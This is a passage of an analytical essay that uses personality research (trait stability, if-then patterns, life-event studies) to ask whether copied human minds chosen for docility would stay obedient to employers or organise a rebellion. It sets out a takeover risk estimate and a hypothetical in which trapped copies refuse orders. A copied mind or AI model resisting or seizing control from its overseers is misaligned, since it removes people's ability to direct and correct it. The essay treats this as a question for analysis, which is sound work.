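Caplan doesn't spell out why docility in one life should carry over to another. Epstein's result is the best support anyone could give him, and the argument would then go like this:

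1. Over many ordinary situations, the template has on average been docile and diligent.
2. A person's average over many situations predicts that person's average over other situations of the same kind.
3. A copy starts with the template's dispositions.
4. The copies will meet situations of the same kind as those in the template's record.
5. Therefore the copies will on average be docile and diligent.

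The employer can check the template's record, aggregation supports the claim about averages, and a faithful emulation would have the template's dispositions by definition. But the argument also assumes that the copies will meet the same kind of situation, and that assumption fails. The Spearman-Brown formula depends on the same assumption, because its derivation treats every act, past or future, as equally good evidence about every other.

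Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the variation between people in single acts comes from a general tendency that shows everywhere. Another 20% comes from how each person reacts to one kind of workplace, which is unrelated to how they react to another kind. The remaining 70% is chance. Two acts in the same workplace then correlate .3, and averages of 30 acts there correlate .93, as in the table. But an average of 30 acts in the old workplace correlates only .31 with an average of 30 acts in the new one, because averaging removes most of the chance variation but keeps the reaction to the old workplace along with the general tendency. Twenty years of records would not help much, since the correlation can never rise above one third.

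The employer can't detect this from the office records. If the whole 30% were general, the records would show the same correlations, .3 between single acts and .93 between averages, but the .93 would carry over to the new job. Hartshorne and May found higher correlations between tests that offered the same temptation, which suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two cases.

Variety does help. On the same assumptions, 30 acts from 30 different kinds of situation correlate about .49 with the average in a new workplace, compared with .31 for 30 acts from one office. A template who has been reliable as a nurse, a soldier and a bookkeeper is more likely to be reliable in a new job than one with the same number of good years in one job. Caplan's humble workaholic with "minimal personal life" has one of the least varied records an employer could find.

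The same gap is easy to miss in the farm comparison. A farmer breeds from the animals that are calm in the farmyard, generation after generation, and keeps their young there, so he selects them in the same place he needs them to be calm. An employer with a scanner chooses once, from people living one kind of life, and sends the copies somewhere else.

Caplan's trial copies are one answer, since they would show how the mind behaves as an emulation. But he proposes the trials to learn what a mind can achieve under "life-or-death incentives", and effort under threat is poor evidence of whether a mind would ever join a revolt. Peter McCluskey, replying under the post, thought the trials would give excellent information only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed so over what the ems would experience as long periods. This is again the assumption that situations are similar, except that behaviour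 is now observed in the new workplace instead of the old office.

The employers in Caplan's scenario also create some of the novelty. After the trials, they tell the copies, "Perform at your potential or we'll inflict horrible pain on you." Very few of the mild, obliging people he has in mind have worked under threat of torture, so their records don't show how they would respond. The threats also fit badly with his point in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile workers don't need to be frightened. An owner who believed that would not make threats, and the copies' lives would then be more like the one in which the template earned its reputation.

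Even if the conclusion held, it would be about average behaviour, whereas "no organised rebellion" means that not even one occurs. In an objection to Hanson, Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. He exempted his own docile ems from this, but the same calculation applies to them with a lower risk per generation. His figures imply about a hundred generations a year, so keeping the yearly risk under 1% would require a risk per generation below about 0.01%. Good average behaviour over one working life is not evidence that the risk is that low.

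### Careers, marriages and the situations people choose

Defenders of traits have a stronger argument than the one from farm animals. Personality scores predict quite a lot outside the setting in which people earned them, and they should predict very little there if most of what lasts is specific to situations. Questionnaires don't sample behavior in any workplace, yet W. W. Norton's textbook cites a 1993 survey by Ones and colleagues in which some kinds of test had an average correlation of .41 with job performance. Funder points to two reviews, by Ozer and Benet-Martínez in 2006 and by Roberts and colleagues in 2007, which connect the Big Five and other traits to important long-term outcomes, including careers, marriages and length of life.

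These outcomes come years later, in jobs and marriages the person had not yet entered when they filled in the form. That is evidence of a general tendency, because habits tied to particular settings would be unlikely to carry over into them. An employer choosing a template would be foolish to ignore this evidence, which is the main reason to expect a carefully chosen mind to do better than a random one in a new workplace.

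These findings are again about averages, because a career or a marriage consists of thousands of acts. The settings are new to the person, but people have always had spouses to get along with and work to finish. The tests of job performance predicted success in the kinds of jobs people already do. None of the findings comes from a setting as strange as a workplace where the staff have no bodies or weekends and most of them are copies of the same person.

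People may be consistent partly because they keep returning to circumstances that suit them. Funder says psychologists have hardly studied this, though early results from his own laboratory suggest that people high in neuroticism more often find themselves in situations that provoke frustration and hostility. If so, traits predict how people's lives go partly because people are free to arrange their lives. Suppose a woman has worked blamelessly for eighteen years at an orderly firm, after walking out of two chaotic ones. Her diligence is genuine, but her record depends partly on her having left those firms. Her copies would start work wherever the employer put them, so her record may be a weaker guide to how they would behave.

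## The case that what lasts is a pattern of reactions to situations

The woman who walked out of two chaotic firms and then worked blamelessly for eighteen years at an orderly one seems to work hard when a firm is orderly and leave when it is chaotic. An employer who averaged her record would miss this pattern and see only mixed results. Some psychologists think that if-then patterns like this one are what lasts in a person. They would expect a copy of her to keep the pattern, so the employer should identify it before deciding where to place the copy.

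Mischel, whose 1968 book had set off the argument, became the best-known defender of this position. He imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is harsh to people he has power over and unusually friendly to people with power over him, and the other does the reverse. A test that adds up aggressive acts gives them the same score. A manager would probably prefer the one who is harsh to his juniors, because the manager sees only that person's friendly side.

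Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare a person's average behavior across situations to climate statistics. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would understand little about why the weather changes. Along with chance influences, averaging removes the person's particular reactions to each situation.

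### How a situation produces an act

Mischel and Shoda describe a personality as a network of five kinds of parts: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans a person can draw on. Each person notices some features of a situation, ignores others, and interprets the situation based on what they notice. The interpretation calls up some beliefs, feelings and goals and suppresses others, and these act on one another until they produce behaviour. The behaviour then changes the situation, and the process starts again.

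Their example is someone waiting for the results of medical tests. She focuses on certain details and interprets them as a threat to her health, which makes her anxious. The anxiety makes her look for more signs of danger, and finding them strengthens her interpretation. She also believes that she can't control what happens, so she expects the worst and starts whatever defensive plans she has. Another patient might notice the same details, interpret them as routine, and read a magazine.

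A person's active thoughts and feelings change from hour to hour, but the way one leads to another stays much the same. Suppose a woman gets irritated when people ignore her, and a man gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. She will be irritable in a quiet office and he in a chatty one, though they may be equally irritable overall. If they swap offices, their moods will swap too, but neither person's pattern of reactions will have changed.

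To check that such a system could work, Mischel and Shoda wrote a computer program with 100 imaginary people, each with their own fixed connections, and exposed them all to the same 15 situations. Most of the imaginary people showed a stable pattern of their own, with an average stability correlation of .66. That figure means little because it depends on how much randomness the programmers put in, as they acknowledge. More interestingly, some of the imaginary people had higher average levels of behavior than others, although the program contained nothing that stood for a general trait. If real people are like this, the averages that trait theorists measure depend partly on the situations a person happened to meet, and a different mix could change the average without changing the person.

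### Children at a camp and students at Carleton College

A simulation can't show that people have such patterns, so Shoda, Mischel and their colleague Wright looked for them in children with behaviour problems at a residential summer camp, and published the main results in 1994. They first asked children and staff to tell them everything they knew about particular campers, and noted the conditions people added without prompting, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they chose five kinds of encounter: another child teases or threatens the camper, another child approaches in a friendly way, an adult praises the camper, an adult warns the camper, or an adult gives the camper a "time out" from the group's activity.

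Observers watched campers aged 7 to 13 over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers scored each child against the other children in the same kind of encounter. This adjusts for the fact that nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, and leaves a profile of the situations in which each child stood out. The researchers then split each child's encounters into two samples, made a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. If the profiles reflected only chance, the correlations would average zero.

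| Behaviour | Average stability of profile, all five kinds of encounter | Average stability, the three unpleasant kinds only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | could not be calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these results, except for the last two figures in the right-hand column. Compliance, the closest thing here to docility, had a pattern. The children even reacted differently to teasing, warnings and time outs, which an outsider might group together as unpleasant treatment. An employer who recorded only that a candidate "copes well with pressure" might be grouping together situations that the candidate reacts to quite differently.

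In a study of conscientiousness published in 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake had already found a hint of this among 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. Undergraduates chose the acts and places relevant to conscientiousness, and the researchers observed the students repeatedly in classrooms, dormitories and the library over a semester. A student's behaviour was steady over time in similar situations but varied greatly from one type of situation to another. Someone could be more conscientious than most students in one place and less conscientious than most in another, and this pattern could last all term.

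Mischel and Shoda later reanalyzed these data and found that students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. Their if-then patterns were steadier, however, with an average correlation near .5, while the other students' patterns had hardly any stability. So an applicant who says that she is always conscientious may be telling the truth, in the sense that she behaves the same way each time she is at her desk and the same way each time she is at home, but her statement gives no information about how she will behave in a third place.

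### How reliable the patterns are

These correlations are averages over many children, and they are much weaker evidence about any one child. A profile has only five numbers, and two lists that short often resemble each other by chance. If both profiles were pure chance and the scores followed the bell curve, about one child in five would still get a correlation of .49 or more, and .49 is the figure for one camper whose profile Mischel and Shoda print. Another of their examples, a child who was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly, has a correlation of .89, which chance would produce about one time in fifty. An employer choosing one person to copy needs a reliable pattern for that person, so it would need to observe many more kinds of situation, many more times.

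The profiles also come from two samples taken in the same summer, so they can't show that a pattern lasts for years. Mischel grants that much of the variation across situations is random.

The camp study used observers. Later research has relied almost entirely on a single method, often self-report, according to the DFG's *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*. (The DFG is Germany's main research funder, and "contingency" is the newer term for an if-then link.) If a man in a bad mood reports both that a meeting was hostile and that he was irritable, a researcher may wrongly conclude that hostile meetings make him irritable. The DFG document summarizes a project that the psychologist Niclas Kuper began in 2024 to test if-then patterns with several methods at once. In *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality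 states*, Kuper, Breil and colleagues used 32,052 assessments of 952 people to study these links, and wrote that nobody had yet examined even their basic properties.

### Predicting one person from that person's own record

If people differ in their if-then patterns, predictions built separately for each person should work. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, tried this with students at Washington University in St. Louis. Several times a day, the students reported how they were feeling and acting, what kind of situation they were in, and whether they had studied, procrastinated or felt lonely in the past hour. Of the 208 who enrolled, 104 gave enough varied reports to use, about 57 each. The researchers built separate statistical models for each student from the first three-quarters of the record and tested them on the last quarter, using each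 report to predict the next one, about four hours later.

| What the models predicted | Average share of correct predictions | Average ability to tell the two kinds of occasion apart (.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 87% | .70 to .76 |
| Procrastination | 82% to 83% | .69 to .70 |
| Studying | 77% to 79% | .63 to .68 |

The share of correct predictions can make a model look better than it is. If a student procrastinates in 15% of reports, a model that always predicts "no" is right 85% of the time, even though it can't tell one occasion from another. The last column avoids this problem by giving the chance that a model rates an occasion when the student went on to procrastinate as riskier than one when the student didn't. A value of about .7 is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable.

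The differences between students are better evidence for the pattern view. In the comparison Beck and Jackson show, no two students had the same set of predictors for procrastination. Feeling disorganised or irresponsible, the obvious warning sign, was an important predictor for only 10% to 15% of students. The best models for most students used both the student's state and the situation. Beck and Jackson conclude that the person-situation debate "was always a false debate".

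But the quarter of each record used for testing came from the same two weeks or so of the same student's life as the rest. Moving a copy into a new kind of work is a much harder test, especially for a model built from one person's record. That record contains no data on conditions the person never experienced, while a model built from many people can draw on those who have experienced them.

### Two candidates with the same docility score

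Suppose two candidates, Joan and Dennis, have each obeyed 95 of every 100 instructions at work for twenty years. Joan defers whenever her boss seems fair, and Dennis defers only when he is free to quit. He has never quit, and may never have noticed that having the option matters to him. Both have had bosses who seemed fair and jobs they could leave. The table's figures are illustrative and assume that each obeys 95 instructions in 100 when their own condition holds and 10 in 100 when it doesn't.

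| Working conditions | Joan obeys | Dennis obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Boss seems fair, quitting possible | 95 | 95 |
| Boss seems unfair, quitting possible | 10 | 95 |
| Boss seems fair, quitting impossible | 95 | 10 |
| Boss seems unfair, quitting impossible | 10 | 10 |

Their whole working lives fall in the top row, where both rules predict the same behaviour, so another thousand instructions from the same offices wouldn't help tell the rules apart. The employer needs a record from one of the two middle rows.

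A careful employer might compare how candidates behave under different conditions, and that could make things worse. Unfair bosses are common, so somebody probably has a record of how people like Joan behave under them, but jobs that nobody can leave are rare outside armies and prisons. An employer who compares candidates under good and bad bosses will see that Dennis obeys both and Joan obeys only the good ones, and will choose Dennis as the more docile. If it then runs a million copies of him on its own machines, with no way to leave, nearly all of them will refuse nearly everything.

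Every copy of Dennis has the same connections, which lead from "I can't leave" to something like "I am trapped" and then to resistance. The copies' refusal would therefore not be the random behaviour that Dai feared. If the employer understood the rule, it could get their obedience back by letting them leave.

### A changed mind and an unchanged mind in a new condition

Dennis behaves in ways nobody has ever seen from him. He hasn't changed, but he is in a situation he never faced in ordinary life. As Mischel and Shoda put it, "when the *if* [the situation] changes, so will the *then* [the behavior]", even if the personality stays exactly the same.

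Something like this may happen in marriages. Mischel and Shoda cite research on people who are highly sensitive to rejection. Early on, such a man may be more attentive and romantic than most, especially with a partner who hasn't yet committed to him. Once they are a couple, he may become controlling or violent when she pays attention to someone else. Mischel and Shoda regard both sides of him as equally genuine, though she may think he has turned into a different person. Even a long courtship may not have shown her how he reacts in the situations that came later.

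On Mischel and Shoda's account, the connections themselves can also change through learning, major events, biological change, or deliberate effort such as psychotherapy, which usually takes repeated attempts. The same situation then produces a different reaction. If a copy of Dennis refuses orders after six months, he may always have been going to refuse once he had no way out, or six months of the work may have embittered him.

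The employer can tell these explanations apart better than a psychologist studying ordinary people could. If Dennis was always like this, he should start refusing around the time he understands that he can't leave, and mostly stop if the employer gives him a way out. A fresh copy from the same template should also refuse. If the six months changed him, a fresh copy should obey at first, and the embittered one may keep refusing even when he is free to go. Replacing the copy helps only if the six months changed him. Otherwise the employer has to change the conditions or the template.

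### Whether new situations are made of familiar parts

A trait theorist can answer that this argument overstates the importance of novelty. W. W. Norton's textbook argues that an employer choosing someone doesn't need to know what the person will do at one place and time, only how the person generally acts "across the various relevant situations of life". People's reputations carry over fairly well to new jobs because new situations mostly recombine familiar features. Copies would face deadlines, dull tasks, rude messages, unclear instructions and bosses of varying fairness, all of which the template has already met.

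Mischel and Shoda's method gives this answer some support. They defined the camp's situations by what happened between people rather than by place, because they wanted to predict behaviour anywhere the same features occurred. For example, an adult's warning is the same kind of event at the lake and in the dining hall.

For recombination to work, though, a person's reactions to separate features have to roughly add up. Ten features that a job either has or lacks, such as hurry, supervision and a way to leave, can combine in 1,024 ways. If reactions add up, the employer can predict all of them from eleven numbers, a starting level and the effect of each feature. If they don't, the employer may need a separate observation for every combination. Ruth, who approved payments in the earlier example, skipped checks when the backlog grew and nobody was waiting on her. If those two conditions had never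 occurred together in the old office, the employer would have seen her handle each one well and expected her to handle both together.

Some features of a copy's life have no close precedent. No human has worked beside a thousand colleagues who share all their memories, or known that their employer will end them on Friday and start a replacement from an old saved state. The template would have to interpret such things through something familiar. One person might think of being ended as falling asleep, another as being fired, and another as being killed. Each interpretation would lead to different feelings and plans, and no one could tell from the template's office record which one the template would adopt.

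The trait theorist is probably right about most of the working day and least reliable about these few conditions, which are also the most likely to make a docile copy resentful. A study could settle much of the disagreement by testing predictions on whole kinds of situation left out of the original data, whereas Beck and Jackson left out the last quarter of the recording period. Researchers would record people in many ordinary settings, estimate both their average behavior and their reactions to separate features of those settings, and then follow them into a setting new to all of them, such as a first winter at a polar station.

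If people's averages predicted their behaviour in the new setting about as well as in another ordinary one, broad traits would be enough. If the averages predicted poorly but the sums of people's reactions to the setting's separate features predicted well, patterns would matter, and known reactions could be combined to predict behaviour in a new setting. An employer should worry if both predictions failed while each person behaved in a new but regular way, month after month. That would mean the setting had brought out reactions that were stable all along but that no earlier record contained.

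In the early 1960s Mischel faced a practical version of this problem when he helped select the first volunteers for the Peace Corps, the American programme that sends people to work in poorer countries. He recalls that he came "face to face again with the same dilemma" he had met in the research on personality tests. His recollection doesn't show whether a record of each volunteer's reactions would have done better.

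## How well adults keep their traits over decades

An employer may want copies that work for decades of their own time, so it needs to know how long a trait lasts as well as how far it carries over to new work. Most of the evidence is on rank-order stability, which psychologists measure by giving the same people a personality test twice, years apart. The longest such study spans 63 years.

### Stability by age and by length of follow-up

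Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 3,217 of these correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to a common gap of 6.7 years between tests to compare ages. The correlation averaged .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, and it levelled off around .74 between ages 50 and 70. On these figures, employers who scanned young people, as Hanson expects, would be copying people whose traits had not yet settled.

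Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), using studies published since 2005 that covered 189 samples and 178,503 people. Stability again rose early in life, but it levelled off in young adulthood, with little evidence of any rise after 25. Their results are the better guide, because many of the older studies were small and used tests only loosely related to the Big Five. If they are right, a 25-year-old is about as safe a template for a copied mind as a 50-year-old, while a teenager is a riskier one. They also found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. Diligence is only part of conscientiousness, so it is probably a little less stable than the figures for conscientiousness suggest.

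Stability also falls as the gap between tests gets longer. Roberts and DelVecchio put the average correlation at .55 over one year, .52 over five, .49 over ten, .41 over twenty and .25 over forty. In *Personality over time* (2021), on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains that textbooks mistake these figures for the stability of personality itself. Measurement error lowers these correlations, because somebody who answers a questionnaire on a good day and again on a bad day gets different scores without having changed.

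To remove the error, Schimmack assumes that a measured correlation is the product of two things. One is the reliability of the test, which is the same whatever the gap. The other is the real stability, which shrinks by a constant factor a every year. The one-year and forty-year figures then give two equations:

.55 = reliability × a
.25 = reliability × a^40

Dividing the second by the first gives a^39 = .45, so the yearly stability a is about .98 and the reliability about .56. With measurement error removed, stability is then .82 over ten years and .45 over forty. In 1984, the psychologist James Conley found the same yearly figure from older studies.

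In a Twitter poll run by Schimmack, 43% of respondents thought the correlation between people's traits one year apart could be no higher than .7. If a correlation of .7 compounded each year, it would fall to .03 after ten years, and people's traits would tell their friends almost nothing about what they would be like a decade later.

The correction is only as accurate as its assumption of a constant yearly rate. Roberts and DelVecchio's five figures lie almost on a straight line, falling by about .008 a year, so they probably come from a line fitted to all the studies. A fitted straight line can't show how the real curve bends, which matters most to an employer with long plans.

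### A lasting share or a slow fade

A correlation could fall with time in two simple ways. Perhaps every influence on a trait wears off eventually, so that stability shrinks by the same factor each year and ends at zero. Or perhaps a share s of the differences between people is permanent, and only the rest fades. If the fading part keeps a fraction a of itself each year, the correlation after t years is

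r(t) = s + (1 − s) × a^t.

The table compares the two, using illustrative values chosen so that the curves meet at ten years. In the first, 60% of the differences are permanent and the rest fade by 10% a year. In the second, all of the differences fade by 3% a year.

| Years between tests | Lasting share of .6 | Everything fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .96 | .97 |
| 10 | .74 | .74 |
| 20 | .65 | .54 |
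| 50 | .60 | .22 |
| 200 | .60 | .00 |

A ten-year study could not tell these apart, and most studies are shorter than that.

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, fitted a model of stable and changing influences to the pooled results of many long-term studies. They attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality to stable influences and 17% to changing ones. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, the changing part was 42% to 56%. So a template's contentment is less likely to last in the long run than her diligence.

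Studies that test people three times can also help test whether part of a trait lasts. If everything fades and the scores contain no error, the correlation between the first and third tests should equal the correlation between the first and second multiplied by the correlation between the second and third. Schimmack applies this to a study that followed students from the start of college to age 40. The correlation averaged .68 across college and .62 from the end of college to age 40, which predicts .42 for the whole period. The actual correlation was .55. The researchers had already removed random error, so the higher correlation is evidence that something in these people did not change.

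A survey of American adults, with three rounds about ten years apart, gave a similar result. In *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), also on Replication Index, Schimmack reports correlations for conscientiousness of .78 between the first two rounds, .83 between the last two, and .77 across the twenty years. For agreeableness they were .79, .81 and .75. With a fade of 3% a year, the ten-year and twenty-year figures would be much further apart.

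But these numbers are also evidence against the 2016 model. Its fading part disappears so quickly that the correlation over twenty years should equal the one over ten. In the survey, the twenty-year correlation was slightly lower for all of the Big Five. Schimmack concluded that the model had overestimated the permanent share. He has also described its result as about 70%, in *Open SOEP* (2019), and more recently as over 50%. Conley commented under the earlier post that people who take the same test repeatedly get practised at it, which makes them look steadier than they are.

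### The longest follow-ups

In 1960 a large American project gave personality questionnaires to high school students. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 of those students' answers with the answers they gave 50 years later. Rank-order stability averaged .23, or .31 after correcting for measurement error, though the correction relied on a two-week retest of only 38 people.

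That figure is nearer to the fading curve's .22 than to the lasting curve's .60, but the participants were about 16 at the start, when traits are still settling. One figure isn't enough to distinguish the models, because either a permanent share of .31 or a steady fade that keeps 97.7% a year would produce it. Telling them apart would take results from the same people at two long intervals, such as 25 and 50 years.

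Follow-ups that began in adulthood are rarer. One that Schimmack tabulates followed 383 people for 45 years. Their scores at the start and end correlated at .33 for neuroticism and .26 for extraversion. Correcting for measurement error, using his reliability estimate of about .73, raises these correlations to roughly .45 and .36.

The 63-year study found the lowest correlations of all. In 1950, teachers in Scotland gave 1,208 pupils aged about 14 one rating on each of six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. An earlier survey had chosen the pupils by birth date to represent all the country's children of that age. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors, 174 of whom rated themselves on the same six scales and asked someone close to them to rate them too. The researchers combined the six ratings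 into a single score for dependability, which is close to what an employer means by diligence. The teachers' scores correlated −.04 with people's own ratings at 77 and −.02 with those of their friends and relatives.

A more complex model that tried to account for the different kinds of rater gave .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, and only the first was statistically significant. Damian and colleagues think the method may explain the poor result, because a teacher rated the child and someone else rated the adult, with one question per trait. Even at 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings by someone who knew them well, so a teacher's rating from 1950 was unlikely to match either closely.

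So the data favour a lasting share over a fade as fast as 3% a year, at least in adults, but the size of that share is uncertain. The twenty-year survey suggests more than half, while the 45- and 50-year follow-ups suggest nearer a third. Schimmack grants that the two models differ mainly over long intervals, where data are scarce. No human record goes much past 60 years, a span that a copy running at 100 times human speed would live through in about seven months.

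### What age does to the average

Group averages for traits also shift with age. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated how many standard deviations each trait's average moves between ages 15 and 90.

| Trait | Change in the average from 15 to 90 |
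|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Extraversion | −0.78 |

A rise of 0.48 standard deviations puts the average 90-year-old above about 68% of 15-year-olds in conscientiousness, if scores follow the bell curve and the spread stays the same. Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. Respondents ranked personality traits among the most stable, though in the surveys, traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or income. This is compatible with Schimmack's complaint that people underrate stability, because average scores can change more than people expect even if individuals keep their rank better than people expect.

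Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006) pooled 92 samples in *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* and found that conscientiousness and emotional stability rise most between the ages of 20 and 40. An employer of copied minds would welcome those changes, but social dominance, which includes assertiveness and self-confidence, rises over the same years. If copies change as people usually do, the copy of a 20-year-old chosen because she is docile would become harder to push around.

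Particular groups can move against the trend. The medical students in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training* became less conscientious by a quarter of a standard deviation over six years, at an age when most people become more so. Individuals also vary widely around the average. Damian and colleagues found that between 20% and 60% of people, depending on the trait, had changed by more than measurement error could plausibly explain.

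Nobody knows whether a copy would mature in this way. If people grow more conscientious because of jobs and families, a copy may or may not have anything equivalent in its life. If the cause is brain ageing, the answer depends on whether the software reproduces ageing, which the employer may be able to switch off.

### A template chosen for being exceptional

Suppose the employer picks someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the correlation with her standing ten years later is .74, as it is on both illustrative curves. The best forecast is that she will then be 2 × .74, or about 1.5, standard deviations above average. The forecast error has a standard deviation of √(1 − .74²), or .67. The average is therefore 2.2 of these smaller standard deviations below the forecast, which gives her about a 1 in 70 chance of falling below average. She will probably still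 be well above average, but by less than when the employer chose her.

The calculation assumes that scores follow the bell curve, that she is typical of people who score this high, that her copies' surroundings change no more than most people's do, and that the employer measured her without error. The last assumption is certainly false. If the test's reliability is .8, about what Conley gives for most personality measures, her true standing on the day of the scan is probably nearer 1.8. The forecast for ten years later then drops to 1.3, and the chance of her falling below average rises to about 1 in 26. The drop from 2 to 1.8 is due to luck in her original score, not to change over time, so all her copies would have the lower standing from their first day.

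Over longer periods the choice of model matters a lot. Again leaving measurement error aside, the chance that she is below average after 50 years is about 1 in 15 if 60% of the differences are permanent, and about 1 in 3 if they all fade at 3% a year. After 200 years it is still 1 in 15 on the first model, but about 1 in 2 on the second. These figures compare her with people her own age, so if copies matured as people do, the rise in the average would make up for some of the loss.

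The two models also differ on the value of a long record. Suppose the employer has a second score from twenty years before the scan, also two standard deviations above average. If everything fades, the old score adds nothing, because the recent one already contains all of its information about her future. If there is a lasting share, two high scores twenty years apart suggest that much of her diligence is lasting. On the same illustrative figures, the second score lowers her chance of being below average 50 years after the scan from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 40. Since the evidence favours some lasting share, twenty years of good work is better evidence of her future diligence than one excellent test.

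### How much of the stability belongs to the surroundings

Most of the long-term studies rely on self-reports. A woman who has thought of herself as careful since school may still describe herself that way long after she stops checking her work, and the questionnaire would then measure the stability of her self-image.

Dropout also distorts the figures, and can do so in either direction. The Scots who took part at 77 had been brighter and more dependable as children than those who did not. With fewer undependable people in the sample, ratings varied less, which tends to lower a correlation. But people whose lives have gone badly wrong are hard to trace, and they may have changed most, so losing them could make personality look more stable than it is.

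For an employer, though, the bigger worry is that the people in these studies mostly went on living the same sort of life. Damian and colleagues suggest that traits may stay stable because of genes and because people seek out similar roles and environments. A copy keeps whatever genes have built into the brain but, like a copy of the woman who left two chaotic firms, loses the chance to choose its surroundings.

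Suppose, for illustration, that the permanent share of .6 consists of .35 from the person and .25 from staying in the same kind of life, and that moving to the new workplace removes the second part. The ten-year correlation then drops from .74 to .49. The forecast for a template chosen at two standard deviations above average falls to about one, and the chance that she is below average rises from 1 in 70 to about 1 in 8. We can't work out the true split from the long studies, because their participants chose most of their own moves.

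## Whether major life events and new surroundings change people

Some people in the long-running surveys lost a job, divorced, or were widowed between one questionnaire and the next. If such upheaval changes traits more than the passing of time does, their answers should show it.

### Ten common events

*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 studies, with 121,187 participants in total, that tested people before and after one of ten events. Six concerned love and family (a new relationship, marriage, childbirth, separation, divorce and widowhood) and four concerned work (graduation, a first job, unemployment and retirement). The tests were about two and a half years apart on average. Most changes were small. The largest change in a Big Five trait was a rise in conscientiousness of 0.28 standard deviations after a first job, measured in only 612 people.

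Age may explain part of that rise, because people usually start their first job at an age when most are becoming more conscientious anyway. Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group of people who hadn't gone through the event. Where researchers had one, subtracting its change lowered the average effect size only from 0.10 to 0.09, so ageing probably accounts for little of the effect. But four in five of those comparison groups were not matched to the people who went through the event, and may have differed from them from the start.

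Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, avoided this problem by comparing people with themselves. They used seven large surveys of 196,256 people in Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Germany, and fitted the same model to each:

score of person i at time t = personal baseline of i + b₁(two years before) + b₂(one year before) + b₃(one year after) + b₄(two years after) + b₅(later still) + effect of age + chance.

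Each bracket equals 1 if the person filled in the questionnaire at that distance from the event, and 0 otherwise. The personal baseline accounts for everything fixed about someone, such as sex or childhood, and people who never had the event help only to estimate the effect of age. So b₃ measures how far people are from their own usual level a year after the event, beyond what age would explain. The method can't remove the effect of something else that changes at the same time, such as an illness that makes a man lose his job and also makes him anxious.

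The table compares the two analyses, in standard deviations. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, and "none" means no statistically reliable change.

| Event and trait | Bühler and colleagues | Haehner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work: conscientiousness | +0.28 (first job) | +0.05 a year after (any new job) |
| New relationship: conscientiousness | +0.15 | none |
| Marriage: openness | −0.18 | −0.05 a year after |
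| Divorce: conscientiousness | +0.10 | −0.09 in the year before, none after |
| Graduation: emotional stability | +0.16 | none |
| Unemployment: conscientiousness | −0.06 | none |
| Unemployment: emotional stability | +0.10 | −0.06 in the year before, none after |
| Retirement: any Big Five trait | none | none |

The two analyses agree on few of the details. Haehner and colleagues based their predictions on the earlier results, but overall the predictions did not match what they found. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026) compared four reviews of this research in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* and found no effect that appeared in all four. Only five effects appeared in three of the reviews, and two of these were that people become more conscientious and less neurotic when they start work.

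The reliable changes in Big Five traits across the seven surveys averaged 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The surveys could detect bigger changes. Widowed people's satisfaction with life was 0.47 standard deviations below their usual level a year after their spouse's death, and 0.26 below it after two years.

Average conscientiousness rises by 0.48 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90, or about 0.006 a year, according to the combined surveys described earlier. A new job therefore raises it about as much in one year as ageing does in eight, assuming ageing raises it at a steady rate. But the effects of life events had mostly disappeared after two years, while the effect of age builds up, so ageing changes traits more in the long run.

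The 2023 analysis gives less clear evidence on whether the changes fade. After separation, divorce and widowhood, changes were larger in studies with longer gaps between tests. But a longer gap also leaves more time for ageing, and most of those studies did not subtract the change due to ageing.

### People who were already different

In a survey, an event can seem to change people only because certain kinds of people are more likely to go through it. Denissen, Luhmann and colleagues (2019), in *Transactions between life events and personality traits across the adult lifespan*, followed a large, nationally representative sample. They found that traits affected which events people went through, and less often that events changed average trait levels. Some of the changes they found went against the idea that parenthood or paid work makes people more mature.

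Beck (2019), in *Selection or Socialization*, tested 12 life events in a sample of 19,627 Germans. When she matched people who went through an event with people who did not but had been about equally likely to, judging by their earlier characteristics, nearly all the events' effects disappeared.

In the seven surveys, people were less conscientious than usual in the year before a divorce and returned to normal afterwards. Probably a bad year had made them careless, or their carelessness had helped to end the marriage. A researcher who compared only the last test before the divorce with the first test after it would conclude that divorce makes people more conscientious.

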